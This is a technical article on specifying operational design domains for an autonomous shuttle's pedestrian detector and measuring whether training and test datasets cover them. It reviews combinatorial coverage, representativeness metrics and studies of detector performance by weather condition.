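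Two annotators can classify the water on the glass from reference photographs, without seeing the gauge reading, and the company can measure how often they agree. The camera's serial number in each file shows whether the image came from the right equipment. The requirement adds nine combinations, whereas crossing the state of the glass with all the attributes of the ODD would give 648 cells to fill. Leaving out the other combinations assumes that drops hide a child about as often as an adult. The company should check this on a sample, because a drop of the same size covers more of a small figure.

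The last requirement is about the labels.

> Annotators overlook no more than one in 500 of the pedestrians in the test images.

Testers compare the detector's output with the labels, so if an annotator and the detector both overlook a person in dark clothing on a wet night, the test records no error. Annotators and detectors are likely to find the same images difficult, so missing labels tend to make the detector look better than it is in the worst conditions. A second team can label a random sample again to verify the requirement. If the sample contains 1,500 pedestrians and the first team missed none, the company can be about 95% confident that the first team misses fewer than one in 500. Both teams may still overlook the same people, so the sample should include staged recordings in which the company knows exactly how many people walked past the camera.

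### Drawing the domain from the data

All of this starts with a written domain. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), instead compute the domain from recorded conditions. Their method is meant for older systems and complex surroundings where experts cannot fully describe the domain, particularly how its parameters depend on one another.

Each record is a list of numbers, such as altitude, speed and time until another aircraft is closest, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The records that the engineers accept as inside the domain become anchor points. Christensen and colleagues first merge records that lie closer together than the recording equipment can resolve, because repeated records of the same condition would otherwise distort the shape of the domain.

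Every anchor $x_i$ then receives a local affinity $\alpha_i(x)$, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. A condition one width away scores 0.61. The affinity of a condition $x$ to the whole domain combines these scores:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If each $\alpha_i(x)$ were the chance that anchor $i$ covers the condition, independently of the others, $\alpha(x)$ would be the chance that at least one anchor does. A condition one width from each of two anchors scores $1 - 0.39 \times 0.39$, or about 0.85. The widths depend on the median distance between neighbouring anchors and on the number of anchors, and for 1,000 anchors the maximum width is about 2.6 median distances. An anchor far from any other has a smaller width, so a stray record enlarges the domain only slightly.

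A condition $x$ is inside the domain if its affinity $\alpha(x)$ is at least a threshold $\zeta$. To set the threshold, the engineers set aside some inside records before building the domain and choose what share of such records they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 99 records set aside and a tolerance of 10%, they take the tenth-lowest affinity as the threshold. A new record from the same source then falls below it with a probability of at most 10%. This limits wrongful exclusions but does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the domain lets in.

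For that purpose the engineers can supply points they know to be outside and set a maximum affinity for them, below $\zeta$. The program finds the point that exceeds this maximum by the most, narrows the bell that contributes most to its affinity, and repeats until every supplied point is below the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends. It can guarantee exclusion only at the points supplied, so they treat it as a supplement to exclusions written by experts.

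They tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises on climbing or descending and one that advises on turning. Earlier research had defined the domains of both as ranges of parameters, so they could compare the results with a known answer. They drew a million test conditions for each system, some of them outside the known domain.

| Result | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
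|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test conditions inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of accepted conditions that were inside it | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of inside conditions accepted, at the 10% tolerance | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method almost never accepted a condition outside the known domain, but it rejected about four in ten valid conditions for one system and more than half for the other. These rejection rates are consistent with the 10% tolerance because it applies to conditions like those in the records, which left large parts of both domains empty.

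In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues excluded encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the tightest outline around the anchors without dents or holes, wrongly included 54.7% of new points from this region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once the program had records from the region as outside points.

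On invented domains with two parameters, the method clearly beat the hull for shapes with dents or separate parts, but standard statistical estimators often did slightly better. A five-parameter domain was much harder, and at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the method accepted 86% of the points outside it. Calibrating the threshold on held-out records largely corrects this, and in those tests the method excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

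The shuttle also has five attributes, but some are not numeric. Christensen and colleagues assigned numbers to the successive advisories of the collision-avoidance systems, which at least have a natural order, and treated the differences as distances. If the shuttle company numbered adults 1, children 2 and wheelchair users 3, the method would treat a wheelchair user as closer to a child than to an adult, and a different numbering would give a different domain.

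### A domain that its data always cover

Drawing a domain around a company's data and then measuring how well the data cover it is circular, because the result will be good whatever the company recorded. Suppose the shuttle company records only from May to August, when the service ends before dark. The computed domain will contain no lit nights, so the company will find no gap in its images, even though the shuttle will run in the dark in November. The gap appears only when somebody compares the domain with the target operational domain (TOD), the real conditions on the route, using the timetable and a year of weather records.

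The procedure can also include unsafe conditions in the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the computed domain reflects where the data are dense, and that unsafe conditions present in the records remain inside it. If the summer recordings include low sun, low sun becomes part of the domain whether or not the detector works in the glare. The company can enter those records as outside points, but only after somebody notices the problem. Christensen and colleagues also drew their anchors and test conditions from the same sources, and did not test how the procedure performs when operating conditions differ from those in development or when records are mislabelled.

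The objection rules out using a computed domain as evidence of coverage. It has less force when the records come from somewhere other than the training set. The company could fit light and rain sensors to the buses that already serve the route and compute a domain from a year of their records. That domain would approximate the TOD, and comparing it with the written ODD could reveal errors in either. Christensen and colleagues set a similar condition for DM-08. Their method can support that objective if independent information about the domain exists. Otherwise, it cannot establish that the ODD is appropriate.

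Restricting a domain to fit the data is sometimes the right decision, as in the take-off example, where the engineers had too few records from below sea level. The constituent's domain still extends to 1,300 feet below sea level, so anyone who compares the two specifications can see the missing range and ask which function covers it. If the engineers had computed the domain from their take-off records alone, neither specification would mention the lower airports.

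## Measuring how well a dataset covers the domain

Once the shuttle company has a written ODD and a set of images, it can assign each image to a cell and count the images in each cell. Completeness depends on which combinations of values appear at all, and representativeness depends on how often they appear compared with how often they occur on the street. Labeling errors make both measures less accurate.

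### Labelling the images

The shuttle company recorded its own images, so it can take lighting and rainfall from its logs and leave the other attributes to annotators. Engineers who reuse other people's images often have no such logs. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) found that driving datasets usually label moving objects well but rarely give more than a general indication of the weather. If the files contain positions and times, engineers can look up the road layout in OpenStreetMap, a user-maintained map, and the weather in Open-Meteo, whose historical values come from weather models. Both sources can be wrong. Ten minutes of rain at 12 mm/h in an otherwise dry hour average out to 2 mm/h, so engineers using an hourly record would label an image from that burst as light rain, although the rain was too heavy for the shuttle's ODD.

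Another option is to ask a model which concepts each image shows. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on this task without training them for it. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, from road markings to types of hail. GPT-4o named the right concept for 40% of the images when it received all 232 concepts in one list, and for 73% when Ünal and colleagues split the task among five "experts", including one for weather and one for signs, and told each to reason in steps. When the model first identified the type of street and then chose only from concepts that fit it, the figure was only 22%, because an error about the street ruled out the right answer.

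With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, and Molmo, a smaller open model, reached 45%. These figures are the share of concepts found. They don't include how often the models reported something that was absent, because each image had only one label. On Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset with fewer and coarser categories, Ünal and colleagues could also count false reports. Gemini found 98% of the labelled objects, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, with 18% wrong. Ünal and colleagues consider the models usable for offline work under human oversight, but unfit to be a standalone ODD sensor in the vehicle. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

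Coverage is hard to measure partly because ODD attributes are often vague. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini et al., 2025) addresses this with a semi-automated system called FODSE. The system uses AI models and retrieved reference material to turn each attribute into a structured specification, and checks whether images in a dataset match it. On two common driving datasets, FODSE correctly classified up to 96.8% of an extended set of lane-marking variants and up to 97.8% of road users.

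Even a highly accurate labelling model can badly distort a count when the condition is rare. Suppose the shuttle's images show 10,000 people, of whom 20 use wheelchairs. A model that labels all 20 correctly but mislabels 1% of the others as wheelchair users is 99% accurate. Yet it counts about 120 wheelchair users, and five in six of those people don't use wheelchairs.

Errors also accumulate across attributes. If a model is right 97% of the time on each of the shuttle's five attributes, and its errors are independent, it puts only 86% of the images in the correct cell.

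The direction of an error also matters. A missed label makes a full cell look empty, so the company runs an unnecessary recording session, while a false label makes an empty cell look full, so nobody collects the missing images. Annotators should therefore check the sparsest cells by hand. At 20 people in each of 216 cells, the required total is 4,320 people, which is few enough to check them all.

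### Counting combinations

With reliable labels, the simplest measure is the share of the 216 cells that contain an image. Adding attributes quickly makes this impractical, so engineers often count smaller combinations instead. The approach comes from software testing, where interactions among a few components account for nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the measure for data. A *t*-way combination consists of one value for each of $t$ attributes, such as "child, dusk" for $t = 2$. If $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid *t*-way combinations and $D^t$ the set of those that appear in dataset $D$, the combinatorial coverage is

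$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}.$$

The shuttle's five attributes have 3, 3, 3, 2 and 4 values. Multiplying the numbers of values in each pair of attributes and adding the ten products gives 89 value pairs. The following twelve images, each of one person, cover all 89 pairs.

| Pedestrian | Light | Precipitation | Road | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Day | Dry | Straight | None |
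| Adult | Dusk | Light rain | Junction | Partial |
| Adult | Lit night | Moderate rain | Crossing | None |
| Child | Day | Light rain | Crossing | Partial |
| Child | Dusk | Moderate rain | Straight | None |
| Child | Lit night | Dry | Junction | Partial |
| Wheelchair user | Day | Moderate rain | Junction | None |
| Wheelchair user | Dusk | Dry | Crossing | Partial |
| Wheelchair user | Lit night | Light rain | Straight | None |
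| Person pushing a bicycle | Day | Dry | Crossing | None |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Dusk | Light rain | Straight | Partial |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Lit night | Moderate rain | Junction | Partial |

Covering every pairing of four pedestrian types with three kinds of light takes at least twelve images if each image shows one person. Those images cover a much smaller share of the combinations of three or more factors.

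| Attributes combined | Possible combinations | In the twelve images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 2 | 89 | 89 | 100% |
| 3 | 261 | 117 | 44.8% |
| 4 | 378 | 60 | 15.9% |
| 5 (whole cells) | 216 | 12 | 5.6% |

The images include a child at dusk, a partly hidden child and a partly hidden person at dusk, but no partly hidden child at dusk. If the detector fails only when all three conditions occur together, a test set with 100% pairwise coverage can miss the failure. A claim of "full combinatorial coverage" in a safety case is therefore close to meaningless unless $t$ is given. Coverage also counts a pair as present whether one image shows it or a thousand do, so a set of twelve images can have full pairwise coverage and still be far too small to measure a miss rate.

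In the 2018 paper *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues project the dataset onto a chosen number of attributes, ignoring the others, and require each remaining combination to have at least as many data points as a weight set by experts. The shuttle company could require five images for each of the 11 pairs that include a child and one for each of the other 78, making 133 required entries. If each pair counts only up to its requirement, the twelve images supply 90 entries, or 68%. Twelve more images, all of children, could supply the rest. Rules that forbid certain combinations make the smallest sufficient set harder to find, and Cheng and colleagues formulate that search as an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

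Engineers can use the same count to plan a dataset before recording it. Christoph Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch did this in *Leveraging Combinatorial Testing for Safety-Critical Computer Vision Datasets* (2020). They model the environment as attributes and values, then use combinatorial testing tools to generate test sets with guaranteed coverage of the interactions. They also apply the method to existing datasets to find what is missing and what to add next. For the shuttle, one session with a wheelchair user on a lit night in moderate rain could fill three missing pairs.

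All of these measures compare a dataset with the written ODD. To compare training data with data from operation, Cody and colleagues use set-difference combinatorial coverage. If $A_t$ is the set of *t*-way combinations that occur in operation and $B_t$ the set that occurs in the training data, it is

$$\frac{|A_t \setminus B_t|}{|A_t|},$$

the share of combinations met in operation that are absent from training. A low value is good here, whereas a low value of ordinary coverage is bad. If the company trains only on summer recordings that end before dark, it has none of the 12 pairs that include a lit night. Suppose it has the other 77 and the shuttle meets all 89 by November. The set difference is then 12/89, or 13.5%.

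Swapping the datasets gives zero because every value pair in the summer recordings also occurs in the November ones. Cody and colleagues show the same asymmetry on images of handwritten digits, which they describe by four attributes, including the digit and the ink density. When they rotate the images by 90 degrees, 28% of the value pairs in the upright images are absent from the rotated ones, while 9% of the pairs in the rotated images are absent from the upright ones. A report of the measure therefore has to state the order of the datasets.

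For the shuttle company, the list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. The percentage counts a pair that occurred once in November the same as one that occurred every evening.

### Requiring every cell

EASA's DM-08 calls for test data that cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness but does not specify how to show this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, April 2026), from DLR, proposes a demanding five-step method. Engineers first remove the combinations of operating conditions that do not matter, and the data must then contain every remaining combination.

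1. Group related parameters. Type and intensity of precipitation, for example, can become one parameter, provided this hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Analyse dependencies between parameters. Some follow exactly from physics, and others are statistical tendencies that engineers estimate from data.
3. Define constraints that remove impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
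5. Test coverage, and create new scenarios for the combinations that are missing.

If $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of bin combinations left after the constraints, the test is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|} = 1.$$

One data point is enough to cover a combination. Under the strict form of the test, even rare combinations must appear in the dataset, so a statistical dependency does not justify leaving one out. Engineers may drop unlikely combinations only if the certification authority accepts this.

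Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Unlike a perception system, it takes as input five values that describe an encounter between two aircraft, so a program can assign each record to a bin without labelling. Assigning camera images to bins, by contrast, can introduce errors.

The database held 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. Stefani and colleagues skipped grouping because there were few parameters, and divided each parameter into bins of equal width. The number of combinations shrank.

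| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Previous advisory and the other aircraft's climb rate reduced to one bin each | 192,000 |
| After the two physical constraints | 76,416 |

One constraint removes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. In the simulations, the other aircraft flies level, and the aircraft with VerticalCAS can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near collision is a separation of less than 100 feet, so ten seconds before the closest approach, only differences up to about 633 feet can lead to one. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range of 1,500 feet can. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the constraints cut the space by 60.2%.

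The constraints reduced coverage from 3.36% to 2.62% because they excluded 4,454 of the 6,455 combinations in the database. The simulations were never meant to cover the domain, so the low figure is no criticism of them. It does show that row count is a poor measure of coverage, since almost two million rows left more than 74,000 relevant combinations empty. The program lists those combinations, and engineers can turn them into new simulations.

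The earlier step, which removed 99.7% of the original space, deserves more attention than the headline reduction of 60%. That step assumes that the previous advisory does not affect coverage, because the advisory describes the system's recent behaviour and not the positions of the aircraft. But the advisory is an input, so a fault that occurs only after a particular advisory could go undetected in a combination that counts as covered. The other aircraft's climb rate has one bin because it never varied in the simulations, although the listed range runs from -3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute. A full score would therefore provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

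The constraint on diverging aircraft has a similar weakness. An aircraft that is below the other and descending is safe only if it keeps descending. If the network wrongly advises it to climb, the two aircraft start to converge, but the constraint has removed the cases in which a test would reveal that error. Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative, but this part of it is conservative only if the network's advice is right.

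They acknowledge that coverage shows only that somebody tested a region, not that the model behaved correctly there. The method also currently excludes parameters with no natural order, which would rule out the shuttle's road types and pedestrian types. In principle, the shuttle company can treat each category as a bin, and then $r_{\text{cov}} = 1$ means that each of the 216 cells has at least one image. None of the cells is physically impossible, so the constraints would be of little use to the company.

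### Checking the proportions

A dataset can fill every bin and still have the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, DLR, August 2026) puts representativeness before completeness, on the grounds that correcting the proportions means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates an earlier completeness check.

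This reason is weaker than it sounds. Adding data cannot empty a combination that is already filled, so a dataset that has passed the completeness test will still pass it. Getting the proportions right first causes more trouble, because adding thousands of rare combinations for completeness can then spoil them. The procedure returns to the start when it finds a gap in completeness, so it would catch the problem, but the company may have to repeat the steps several times.

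The representativeness check needs a target distribution for every parameter. Stefani and colleagues take it from real operation where such data exist, otherwise from reference simulations, then from physical assumptions, and finally from experts. Every bin of the parameter must contain at least one sample before the comparison counts. They then measure how far the data are from the target. One measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

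$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of data that the target assigns to bin $x$ and $Q(x)$ the share actually there. It is zero when the two match. The other is Cramér's V, which summarises the overall size of the deviation. Their scale rates a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure, and they point out that these limits are their own guidance and have no regulatory status.

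They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance lists as an option, and abandoned it. The test checks whether a difference from the target could be due to chance, and with nearly two million rows even a trivial difference is too large to be explained that way. It rejected the distribution of the time to closest approach, even though that distribution was almost exactly uniform, as intended. The other two measures gave the following results for the vertical system.

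| Variable | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

Most of the simulated altitude differences were within 500 feet, while the target spread them over 2,800 feet in each direction. The failure is partly due to the target, which Stefani and colleagues assumed. They acknowledge that altitude differences in realistic encounters are mostly small, so the data may be closer to reality than the target is.

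The divergence is also sensitive to how the calculation treats empty bins. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues assign each one a share of one in a million. With natural logarithms, each empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds about 0.09. If seven of a hundred such bins are empty, the dataset gets a failing grade, even if its data is spread evenly over the other 93.

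The check examines one parameter at a time, so a set of shuttle images could have the right share of lit nights and the right share of moderate rain but no images of rainy nights. The completeness test would reveal that gap, but neither test would reveal the shortage if the set had one such image when hundreds would be expected in operation.

### When nobody knows the proportions on the street

Both the target distribution and the weights in an average miss rate describe the target operational domain (TOD), and a company that has not yet run its service knows the TOD only from small samples and guesses. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, at the University of Warwick, make that uncertainty part of the measurement. They consider only conditions that lie in both the TOD and the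 ODD, and divide them into categories like the shuttle's cells. An expert guesses that category $k$ has a share $y_k$, and the guess counts as much as $n_0$ real observations. After $n$ observations, of which $c_k$ fall in category $k$, the estimated share is

$$\hat{\theta}_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}.$$

Nobody can say exactly how much weight a guess deserves, so $n_0$ is a range, and so is the result. One of the two measures of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in the test suite and the estimated shares in the TOD. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

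Suppose the shuttle company guesses that 30% of its pedestrians will appear on lit nights, and gives that guess the weight of between 5 and 20 observations. It then sees 200 pedestrians on the route, 20 of them on lit nights, so its estimate is between 10.5% and 11.8%. If a third of the people in its test set appear on lit nights, the distance for this attribute, counting only lit night against the rest, is between 0.22 and 0.23. With only 20 pedestrians, two of them on lit nights, the estimate would be between 14% and 20%, and the distance between 0.13 and 0.19.

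The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only how much weight the guess receives. The 200 pedestrians are also a sample, and 20 out of 200 is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 15%, which would put the distance between roughly 0.18 and 0.27.

The numerical example from Warwick has five attributes with two values each, which give 32 categories. Its suite of 1,600 invented scenarios deliberately contains too many hard conditions, such as bad weather and night. With $n_0$ between 5 and 20, the total variation distance is between 0.00114 and 0.00452, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.00004. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the suite is highly representative.

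That result is surprising for a suite built to be unrepresentative, but the distances suggest a reason. For $n_0$ of 5, 10 and 20, they grow in proportion to $n_0/(n_0 + 1600)$, which is what the formula gives if the 1,600 observations of the TOD have the same frequencies as the suite. The estimate then moves towards the suite whatever the suite contains, so the distance is bound to be small. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the dependence between the two sources as future work. The method is sound if the observations come from elsewhere, such as the buses that already serve the shuttle's route.

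The University of Warwick and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, have combined completeness and representativeness in a framework called OASISS. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps. Assessors first check completeness against both the ODD and the conditions the system is likely to encounter. They then check whether conditions such as rainfall appear in the data as often as in the area of deployment. Finally, the developer may argue that the system is safe despite not meeting a requirement.

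OASISS checks a dataset for likely conditions as well as those in the ODD. If a system is not designed for snow but is meant for London, where it occasionally snows, OASISS looks for snow in the data, which a test of the ODD alone would not do. The shuttle company keeps its vehicles in the depot when it snows, but snow can start halfway along the route. Testing the detector on snowy images would show whether it still finds people while the shuttle pulls over.

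The university also claims that the framework will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough to operate. Checking datasets is not enough to determine this, because it shows what the developers trained and tested on but not how well the vehicle performed.

### Scenarios that fit no category

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) defines two coverage measures for scenarios, which describe how a situation develops over time, such as another car cutting in. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD. Type II coverage measures whether the scenarios account for everything relevant in the driving data. The measures described so far don't check this, since they give every image a place in the domain.

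For Type I they attach tags to scenarios, for example "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If there are $I$ tags and $J$ categories, $N_{ij}$ scenarios in category $j$ have tag $i$, and engineers want at least $n$ of each, the coverage is

$$\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \min\left(1, \frac{N_{ij}}{n}\right).$$ A combination stops adding to the score once it has $n$ scenarios, so a huge number of ordinary scenes cannot compensate for a missing one.

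The measures were tested on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones on German motorways. With 18 tags and ten scenario categories, Type I coverage was complete for $n = 10$ but fell for larger $n$, because the rarest combination occurred only 12 times.

The Type II score is the share of moments that belonged to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the score to 100%, but so would adding "driving on a motorway", which is so broad that it describes almost nothing. False detections also inflate the score by assigning moments to scenarios that never happened, and missed detections lower it.

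The shuttle company can adapt the Type II check by counting the people in its recordings who fit none of its four pedestrian types. If annotators put 3% of people in an "other" class, and most of those are riding electric scooters, the company has found a gap in its ODD that counting within the 216 cells would not reveal. The check misses people who don't appear in the recordings or whom annotators overlook, so it is one modest way among several to find conditions that nobody listed.

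### Balanced and representative data

A complete dataset and a representative one can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector. In this example, 0.5% of the pedestrians on the route use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 4% of wheelchair users and 0.2% of everyone else. The company compares two test sets of 4,320 people each. The representative set follows the proportions of the street, and the complete set has 20 people in each cell, so a quarter of them use wheelchairs.

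| | Street proportions | 20 people per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | About 22 | 1,080 |
| Expected misses among them | About 1 | About 43 |
| Expected miss rate over the whole set | 0.22% | 1.15% |

If the limit is 0.5%, the detector passes on the representative set and fails on the balanced one. The lower figure is the correct average for this route, but there is a 41% chance that the representative set would contain no missed wheelchair users, in which case the company would not learn that the detector is 20 times worse for them. The balanced set makes the weakness obvious but overstates the average.

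Weighting each cell by its share of the TOD recovers the average from the balanced set and makes it easy to update. If the route changes to pass a hospital and wheelchair users make up 5% of pedestrians, the average rises to 0.39%, and no new images are needed to calculate it. The average would reach the limit if wheelchair users made up about 8%. But the weights are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the average, and weighting cannot correct for differences that the cells ignore. If the wheelchair users in the balanced set are all volunteers on the same model of chair, the 4% measured for them may be wrong for the chairs on the street.

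Balanced data are therefore better for finding weaknesses and for supporting a claim that the miss rate is acceptable in each condition. Developers also want extra examples of hard conditions for training. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one practitioner described selecting more samples from the parts of the ODD where a model performs badly, such as night or snow.

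Representative data are needed for the weights. They also help with conditions that nobody listed. Recordings staged from a list will mostly miss such conditions, but a camera that records whoever happens to pass will capture them about as often as they occur, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the domain is still unseen.

A single test set must be very large to match the proportions of the street and also include enough people in the rarest cells. If the rarest cell accounts for one pedestrian in a million, the set would need 20 million people to include 20 from that cell. The shuttle company is better off with two test sets, one recorded in ordinary service and left as it is, and another that it fills cell by cell.

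## Whether coverage predicts how well perception works

Stefani and colleagues check coverage without running the model. A company that cites their result in a safety case is therefore also inferring, from the presence of moderate rain in the data, that the detector works in moderate rain.

### The premise written as a formula

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) expresses this inference in formal logic for a network that draws boxes around pedestrians. It defines a detection as safe if the box fully contains the pedestrian, because planning software may treat everything outside the box as free space. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that cuts off part of a pedestrian can score above 0.5, and higher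 than an oversized box that contains the whole pedestrian.

Their remedy is to enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors that any training image required, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. By construction, the enlarged boxes then contain every label in the training data. To extend this to the whole ODD, they need a premise that the training data are a "faithful approximation" of it:

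$$\forall B, F_1, F_2:\ \bigl[\forall d \in T:\ B(F_1(N(d)), F_2(d))\bigr] \rightarrow \bigl[\forall d \in O:\ B(F_1(N(d)), F_2(d))\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the set of training images, $O$ the set of all images that can occur in the ODD, and $N$ the network. $F_1$ is any processing of the network's output, such as enlarging the boxes. $F_2$ is any fact about the image, such as the pedestrian's true position, and $B$ is any relation between the two, such as "contains". In words, any such relation that holds on every training image also holds on every image in the ODD.

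Cheng and colleagues checked the argument with a theorem prover, a program that verifies proofs, and found that the conclusion did not follow even with this premise. The evidence was about labels and the goal was about pedestrians, so they had to add the premise that every label contains its pedestrian. An engineer who had full confidence in the original evidence and combined it by a standard rule for weighing evidence would have had full confidence in the unsupported conclusion. They therefore treat confidence figures combined this way as upper bounds.

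They describe the premise as extremely strong and use it for simplicity. Taken literally, it is never true of a real dataset. Let $B$ be the statement "this image is in the training set". It holds for every training image, so the premise implies that it holds for every image in the ODD, which means the company has already collected them all. A usable version has to be limited to one property, such as containment, and allow errors at a stated rate. Cheng and colleagues mention learning theory as a source of bounds on that rate, but the standard bounds assume that the training images come from the same distribution as the images in operation. A company that fills a dataset cell by cell deliberately departs from that distribution.

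Suppose the shuttle company enlarges each box by a factor of 1.9, and a man then crosses the road pushing a bicycle with a long trailer. The network draws a box around the man and the front wheel, which would have to be enlarged by a factor of 2.5 to cover the rest. The statement about the training images is still true, but the enlarged box is too small. Counting cells would not have helped, because the man belongs in the cell for people pushing bicycles, which the company has filled. Enlargement also does not help when the network draws no box around a pedestrian.

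### Experiments on coverage and error

A weaker claim is that models make more mistakes on data whose combinations of values differ from those in training. The main evidence comes from Virginia Tech, where Cody and colleagues reported this link for images of handwritten digits. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) extended the work to six public datasets, all tables of numbers or categories, describing wines, rice grains, yeast proteins, cars, tumours and a balance scale.

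They split each dataset ten times into 80% training and 20% test data and trained three simple classifiers. They then divided the test examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. For each group, they calculated the share of value combinations in the training data that were missing from the group. They took a large difference between the two shares as a sign that coverage predicts error. They repeated the calculation after metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart.

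Cody and Freeman made 18 comparisons, using combinations of two, three and four values on each of six datasets. Metric learning widened the gap in ten, made no significant difference in five and narrowed it in three, all on the rice data. Even this moderate result probably overstates the benefit, because they counted only the best of three forms of metric learning in each comparison. They also fitted the transformations to all the data, including the class labels of the test examples, which would not be available in operation.

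The two groups also differ in size. One classifier got 92% of the rice grains right, so a test set of 762 grains divides into about 701 right and 61 wrong. Even if the errors are random, the 61 will show fewer combinations than the 701 and so lack a larger share of the combinations in the training set. This effect would widen the gap as accuracy rises, which is the pattern Cody and Freeman report. The only case where they found almost no gap was a yeast classifier that was right 48% of the time, which makes the two groups about equal in size. They describe no correction for size, so the study doesn't establish that the errors fall on unusual combinations. Comparing the errors with a random sample of the same number of correct answers would test this.

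Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, used coverage to decide which examples to label next. Their most successful method multiplied the model's uncertainty about an example by a score for the missing combinations the example would supply. This method came first in six trials, while query by committee, which ignores coverage and picks examples that are hard for several models, came first in seven.

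All of this concerns small tables, where the attributes are the model's entire input. The shuttle's five attributes briefly describe an image with millions of pixels, so their coverage is likely to predict the detector's errors less well than coverage of a table's attributes predicts a classifier's errors.

### Detectors scored by condition

Detectors can be scored separately in each condition, so their performance can be compared directly with what was in the training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another driving dataset, ACDC. The table gives results for YOLO11m, which had the best scores. Average precision combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share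 of its detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. The middle column averages it over cars, buses, trucks and people.

| Condition | In training? | Average precision, four classes | Average precision, people | Share of people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Yes | 0.68 | 0.64 | 55% |
| Fog | No | 0.69 | 0.57 | 45% |
| Rain | No | 0.52 | 0.49 | 42% |
| Snow | No | 0.52 | 0.58 | 47% |
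| Night | No | 0.32 | 0.42 | 36% |

The overall score did not fall in fog but fell by more than half at night, although a coverage measure would rate the four missing conditions alike. The night figure exaggerates the problem, because buses and trucks make up half of the average and the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. For people, the fall was about a third. The clear images also come from a different dataset, so some of the differences may be due to the cameras or the places. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, avoids this by rendering identical simulated scenes with and without bad weather. Every adverse condition lowered the scores, mostly because the detectors missed more drones rather than raised more false alarms.

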